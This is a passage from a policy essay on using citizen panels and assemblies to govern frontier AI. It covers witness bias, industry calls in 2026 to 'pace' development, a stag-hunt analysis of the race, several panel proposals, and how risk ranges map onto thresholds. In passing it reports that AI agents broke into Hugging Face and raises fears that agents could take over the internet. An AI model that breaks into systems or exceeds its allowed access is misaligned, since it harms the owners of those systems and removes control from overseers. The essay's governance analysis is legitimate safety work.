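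Publishing reasons and vote counts takes little effort, and both Abiri's argument and these comments suggest that it helps. But these details are easy to leave out, as the Swiss panel's report does with the results of its votes.

### What witnesses do to a panel

Researchers have seen experts influence panels in several ways. The observers in France saw some witnesses push for particular measures, and Petit and Oleart found that the Belgian organisers changed their speakers to improve members' mood about AI. Eoin O'Malley, a political scientist with experience of Irish panels, considered the choice of experts "highly significant", according to Equality by Lot's *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016). In an earlier experiment by O'Malley and colleagues, members of a citizens' jury responded differently depending on whether the experts agreed. If that holds generally, an organiser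 can steer a panel by inviting only witnesses who agree with one another, even if everything they say is true.

Measuring how far a given set of witnesses moves a panel is much harder. Surveys before and after show that members' opinions changed, but not whether other witnesses would have changed them differently. To find out, organisers would have to run two panels on the same question with different witnesses. If each panel had 50 members and about half of them supported a proposal, support would have to differ by about 20 percentage points between the panels before chance became an unlikely explanation. Members of a panel also influence each other, so the true threshold is higher. Witnesses who moved support by ten points could therefore decide a close vote without their effect being detected.

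With evidence this thin, the case for each protection rests partly on reasoning:

The Equality by Lot article concludes from O'Malley's experience that panels need balanced briefs from opposing sides, and Pamuk's science court applies the same principle. This directly addresses the problem of experts who all agree, provided that witnesses can question each other. In France, witnesses spoke in turn and could not do so. Balanced briefs work less well when an issue has more than two sides, or when one side has far more money to prepare its case.

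Letting members choose witnesses takes the choice away from an organiser with an interest in the result. Members of the Irish panel had some say through a steering group, while the French organisers left some requests unanswered. But members can ask only for viewpoints they know exist, and they know least at the start. The best time to choose is probably after the first round of evidence, with money and days set aside for the new witnesses. Letting members choose may also reassure outsiders, who might think organisers pick experts to steer the process.

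If members discuss the subject and record their opinions before the briefing, the organisers have a baseline, and members can notice when a presentation leaves out something they care about. The Belgian organisers gave a similar reason for starting from citizens' own thoughts and feelings, although they still controlled the speakers who came later. But an early discussion can entrench opinions before members know the facts, or let a confident member set the direction. A private written vote before anyone speaks would avoid most of these problems and take almost no effort.

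Christiano's mechanisms suggest another safeguard, which is to publish the briefing and witness list before the panel meets so that rival specialists can object while mistakes can still be corrected. Lay members then need only learn that qualified people dispute a claim, without having to settle the dispute themselves. This would not work for evidence too dangerous to publish, so a panel that relied on such evidence would need some other independent check on whoever selected it.

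## Proposals for joint bodies on frontier AI

In autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to say that development was moving too fast and called for efforts to "pace" it. Two supporters of citizen panels proposed that a panel should set the pace. Other writers had already proposed bodies combining experts and citizens for related decisions, such as which principles a model should follow. None of the proposed bodies yet has a say over a frontier model.

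### The calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk, though he thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

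Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation, but none of the three steps gives the public a role.

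OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown, and the president told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

Other critics accepted the case for slowing down but objected to who was making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, criticised Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, a judgement about acceptable risk that nobody had elected him to make.

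"Pacing" also had no agreed meaning. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing, unlike a pause, means choosing how fast to go, but complained that nobody knew how to put it into effect. On 30 November both companies became more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter article *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

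The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Engineers can measure that, but the result does not determine where the limit should be. Measurement also cannot settle the choice between 14 and 90 days, which depends on how much delay people will accept for how much safety.

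### The race as a stag hunt

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) responds to the September calls by asking why companies that agree on slowing down still cannot do it. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. The paper describes an inner race among American companies and an outer race between the United States and China. The companies' best argument against binding rules is that any restraint might let China win, and ending the outer race would remove that excuse.

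Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

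The difference between the games shows up in some invented payoffs for one of two companies:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 | 3 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3. The company should therefore hold back if it thinks *q* is above three-quarters. Convincing it of this is enough, and nobody has to force it. This gets harder with more rivals, because a single one that races is enough to make holding back fail. If a company has five rivals and each is 95% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 77%, just above the threshold. A sixth rival lowers it to 74%, and the company should race.

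Landemore and Tang conclude that the solution is assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators with employee-like access could provide verification by reporting whether a company is keeping its pace. Landemore and Tang argue that these evaluators cannot also be the witness, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. A rival company would have reason to doubt the evaluators' reports, and a rival government would have even more. The proposed witness is instead a citizen panel that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

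### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends on the payoffs in the table. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance would then be useless, because proof that the rival is holding back would make it easier to take the lead. Trump's remark suggests that he sees the game this way. Amodei's plan does not fit a stag hunt between equals either. He wants to slow down while keeping the American lead and export controls on China, and a government gains less from a slowdown that keeps it behind.

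Landemore and Tang reply that a lead is worth little if the race ruins everyone, including the leader. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks such ruin is likely enough. The two sides may therefore see different incentives because they disagree about the danger, and better evidence from experts could do more to change that than any witness.

A panel would also have difficulty serving as a witness, because its members could not inspect a data centre and would have to rely on the evaluators' reports. A government that thinks the evaluators are lying has no reason to believe citizens who repeat what they said. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles in 1987, each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. A panel could help more with the other weakness Landemore and Tang identify, the companies' power to define the thresholds. Members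 with no stake in either company or country could set limits that neither side had written for its own benefit. Even then, the US government would want to know whether the Chinese members could speak freely, and the Chinese government might ask who had recruited the other members.

### Landemore's three tiers

The idea of a worldwide panel on AI is older than the pacing debate. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) wrote in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that sortition suited the AI revolution. By August 2026 Landemore still preferred meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global panel, but feared that there was no longer time for this alone. She proposed starting with something faster and replacing it in stages:

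1. **A consultation by chatbot.** The big AI platforms would ask their users what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for each region so that real disagreements stayed visible.
2. **An online deliberation.** People from around the world would discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI facilitators, and could correct or replace it.
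3. **Panels and referendums.** Local and national panels would consider the main issues, and a final global panel, ideally convened by the UN, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The first tier would be very large. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February, about 11% of the world's population. The method also has some precedent. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But consulting users is not sortition, because it leaves out people who do not use a chatbot and those who ignore the question.

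Landemore admits this and replies that most early constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. She also cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries, which found that the models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent and that their answers covered a narrower range of moral views than people's do. She suggests that a dialogue among several models might leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would control all the models.

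The larger risk is that, under Landemore's plan, the companies' models would write the first version of a text meant to limit those companies. In France, the government gained an advantage over Parliament by writing the first version of the climate bill. If the later tiers ran out of money or time, the models' version would be the only one. The plan also covers a broader subject than pacing. Asking "What should it never be allowed to do?" can produce a list of prohibitions, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what chance of breaking them is acceptable.

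### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a narrower body with more power. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, drawn by lottery for two-year terms, would choose three documents that set out how a model should behave. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

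Members would first spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by experts in government and industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would probably be central to choosing and vetting them. Frontier developers, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions. CAISI would analyse each one, test how models trained on it perform and recommend a review if capabilities changed, but it would not choose among them. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the selection.

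Frazier prefers this to leaving the choice to Congress, because a large part of the public would reject its decision out of hand. He also sees limits in the alternatives Meta has tried. Too few users voted when the company put some of its policies to a ballot, and its Oversight Board consists of lawyers and other prominent people with no direct link to users.

The council has a defined role in a real decision, and its choice would bind any company that wanted the contracts. But members would select three constitutions from submitted texts, and a company could follow any one of them. If the council picked the documents that three leading developers already use, those developers would change nothing. A rule that at least one of the three must come from outside the industry would help, but a company could still ignore that one. The proposal also covers only how a model behaves. A model could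 follow an excellent constitution in ordinary use and still be too dangerous to release if thieves could copy and retrain it.

### Experts first, or citizens before and after

The Odyssean Institute, a non-profit organisation, has proposed a method for large and uncertain risks in general. In its Odyssean Process, experts first forecast dangers. Analysts then examine how different policies would turn out in many possible futures, and a citizen panel deliberates on the results. This analysis looks for a policy that works acceptably well in most futures, which may not be the best policy for the most likely one. It suits frontier AI, where forecasts differ widely. But panel members could only compare futures the analysts had modelled, so the analysts would influence the panel much as the people who choose its witnesses do.

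*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, the August 2026 essay that warned about hazardous information, instead divides the work by time into four tasks. Panels are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these questions need reflection and no incident requires an immediate answer. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents. In an emergency, officials should act quickly within limits that a panel helped set beforehand. Afterwards, a panel should judge whether the institutions acted legitimately.

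Setting bounds beforehand is the most useful of these ideas. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can disprove an alarm within 30 minutes is one such bound, and a panel could have debated whether 30 minutes is right and who should carry the burden of proof. The essay's four tasks do not include the ordinary decision to release a model, which is neither an emergency nor a review. Diagnosing an incident is also less purely technical than the essay suggests, since deciding whether agents "lost control" or merely "made an error" largely determines who is blamed.

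The table compares the proposals. Some entries are inferences from how a proposal would have to work.

| Proposal | Who frames the question? | Who chooses the evidence? | Who sets the acceptable level of risk or cost? | Who takes the final decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A panel as witness (Landemore and Tang) | Companies and governments, when they commit themselves to a pace | Evaluators inside the companies | The panel, in place of the companies | Each company and government, which can break its commitment |
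| Three tiers (Landemore) | AI companies at first, the UN for the final panel | Mainly the participants, with AI models summarising their views | The public, in broad terms | Governments and companies |
| Constitution council (Frazier) | The procurement rule; outsiders submit the options | CAISI and experts from government and industry | The council, by choosing three constitutions | The council, for federal contracts only |
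| Odyssean Process | Experts, by forecasting the main dangers | Experts and analysts | The panel, by comparing policies | Existing authorities |
| Values and review (*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*) | Public authorities | Specialists | The panel, in advance | Officials, with a panel's review afterwards |

In four of the five proposals, a citizen panel sets the acceptable level of risk while experts control most of the evidence. These roles are harder to separate when the evidence consists of a wide range of estimates.

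### A threshold and a range

Suppose a citizen panel has defined a catastrophe and decided that no model may have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing one. Evaluators then estimate that a new model's chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year. These numbers are invented, but a hundredfold range is plausible for an event that has never happened. The limit falls inside the range, so whether the model meets the limit depends on which figure in the range somebody uses.

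| How to treat the range | Figure to compare with the limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the low end | 1 in 10,000 | Release |
| Take the middle by ratio | 1 in 1,000 | Exactly at the limit, so release |
| Average, if each tenfold step is equally likely | About 1 in 465 | Refuse |
| Average the two ends | About 1 in 200 | Refuse |
| Take the high end | 1 in 100 | Refuse |

The middle by ratio is √(1/10,000 × 1/100), or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end. Specialists often use it for quantities that range over several powers of ten. The third row is the average if the chance is equally likely to fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 or between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and is spread evenly by ratio within each range. That average is (0.01 − 0.0001) ÷ ln 100, or about 0.00215.

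The averages fit the question most people would think the panel had asked. If half of 10,000 such models had a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100 and the other half had a chance of 1 in 10,000, they would cause about 50 catastrophes a year, nearly all of them from the first half. The limit allows ten. The ratio method does not show this because it gives the low estimate as much influence on the result as the high one, although the high one accounts for nearly all the harm. If only these two estimates were possible, the model would meet the limit only if the high one had at most a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

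Taking the high end makes sense for members who distrust the evaluators' judgment of what is likely or who want a safety margin, but it sets a standard that is very hard to meet. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, showing directly that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of operation by similar models without a catastrophe. Developers would have to support the claim in other ways, such as by showing that their safeguards rule out the worst scenarios.

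If experts choose how to reduce a range of risk estimates to one figure, they also decide what the panel's limit means in practice. One team of evaluators takes the geometric mean of the lowest and highest estimates and reports "about 1 in 1,000", so the model is released. Another team with the same data takes the arithmetic mean and reports "about 1 in 200", so the model is held back. Both teams are honest, but if they publish only the final figure, outsiders can't see that the choice of method decided the outcome. A team that hopes the developer will hire it again has a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

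**If citizens choose it**, they do so before any particular model is awaiting a decision. The model fails if they require the average to be below 1 in 1,000, and it fails by a factor of ten if they require the high end to be below that. Either way, the developer knows the rule in advance and can work towards it. Members don't need advanced mathematics for this, since the comparison between 50 catastrophes and ten is most of the argument, but they do need to hear what a refusal would delay, such as medical research. The weakness of this approach is that a rule written in spring can't take account of a more dangerous model that a rival releases in autumn.

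**If ministers choose the row** when the model is ready, they can take the rival into account, and voters can remove them. But they can also pick whichever row gives the answer they want, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 would not restrain anyone. British ministers' decision on the NICE threshold, announced as part of a trade deal, shows the kind of pressure ministers would face. It would be safer for the panel to fix the limit and the treatment of ranges, and for ministers who want an exception to declare it openly instead of reinterpreting the evidence.

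The panel would also have to decide whether to limit the risk from each model or the total risk to society. If ten models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1%.

### Speed

Citizen panels have so far been too slow to take part in a decision like the release of Astra, but several supporters say they can be quicker. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on safety review, economic change, rights and global common goods, plus another to resolve conflicts between them. It argues that each jury could reconvene quickly.

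In 2024, after a wave of fraudulent advertisements using fake videos of famous people, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and drew 447 volunteers by lottery to deliberate online. An AI system combined the proposals from 44 virtual rooms. Tang, who was the minister responsible, reports that 85% of the members agreed with the result and the rest said they could live with it. A law followed with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year, according to Tang. The members had an easier subject than a frontier AI threshold, because hardly anyone defends fraud and the evidence was easy to see.

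DemocracyNext instead suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow things down on purpose, just enough to reach a legitimate decision. The proposed waiting periods make this more practical. The Global Assembly of 2026 met for eight weeks. A panel of that length would fit within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, if it already existed and its members knew the subject, but not within the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted.

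The August essay's answer is the strongest for release decisions, because a panel that sets limits beforehand does not need to hurry. Some limits go out of date faster than others. A rule about a particular hacking test may be obsolete in months, while a judgment about what chance of catastrophe is tolerable should last for years.

### Secret evidence

How much secrecy matters depends on what the panel is doing. To set a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, members need to understand how bad a catastrophe would be and what society would give up by being cautious, but they do not need to see a working attack.

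A panel that reviews an incident needs more detail. Software flaws lose much of their danger once developers have fixed them and users have installed the fix, so a review could wait until then. Instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous, so a second team of evaluators could instead check whether the first team's summary was fair, though panel members would still be trusting specialists. The open ledger of every hearing that *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* recommends could not include such evidence.

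Companies can also use secrecy for their own benefit. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it cannot veto its embedded evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. A panel should therefore learn how much the company removed and why, and someone independent should see the full text.

### Who briefs the panel

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also claims that random selection protects panels against capture. Lobbying members before the draw is indeed hard, because nobody knows who they will be. But Frazier's council would sit for two years with lucrative contracts at stake, so companies would have plenty of time to get to know its members. Companies could influence members more easily through their briefing, because Frazier's plan has the industry help compile the training materials, and the jury theorem implies that a bigger panel cannot make up for slanted evidence.

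Relying on evaluators shifts the problem to them, because those who depend on a company for access risk losing that access if they brief a panel against it. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits by such organisations, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

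A panel could hear from two teams of evaluators, one of them chosen by the developer's critics and paid from public funds. In the threshold example, the second team might report a different range, and members would learn more from the difference between the reports than from either one alone. Two teams would cost more, and few people have the skills to staff them. A law would also have to give the second team access to the model, because companies have little reason to volunteer it.

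### Advice without force

Most of the proposals leave companies free to ignore the panel. Landemore compares her global text with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite, so that breaking it damages a state's reputation. She concedes that many signatories violate it daily. The comparison also makes her proposal look a little stronger than it is, because the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948, so campaigners could hold governments to a text they had adopted themselves. A text by citizens and chatbots would have that advantage only if governments endorsed it.

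The declaration also took decades to gain its influence, which is too slow given the urgency Landemore describes. Frazier's proposal to use federal contracts would work sooner. He expects few companies to refuse such profitable business and thinks private buyers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. However, contracts give no control over a model that a company keeps for its own use, such as Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", and it is through this internal use that AI helps to build its successors.

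Landemore and Tang would say that force is unnecessary if every company prefers a shared slowdown to racing, as in a stag hunt. That holds for companies that expect to benefit from a shared slowdown. For the others, a regulator needs legal power to refuse a release, and a panel can influence its decision by setting the standard it must apply.

### States that refuse

The governments of the United States and China matter most but are the hardest to persuade to join. Landemore argues that a state that refused would lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable arrangements for chips and computing. Losing the credibility or the research might matter to them. Losing the chip arrangements would matter little to the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips, or to China, which already faces American export controls.

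The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, objected in June 2026 to relying on a coalition of democracies. It called for a UN process on how to verify what frontier developers are doing, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give poorer countries a voice that they lack in Amodei's second step, but the US and China would still have to let inspectors in.

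Pressure could also come from inside the refusing states. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and people can support a slowdown in a poll without having thought about China. A national panel could ask its members to consider China and then publish their conclusions. If they still wanted a slower pace, the president would find it harder to dismiss the idea as the work of "negative forces", his phrase in September. In China no independent body could easily run such a panel, so this route might restrain only one side, which is the outcome each hunter in the parable fears. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay.
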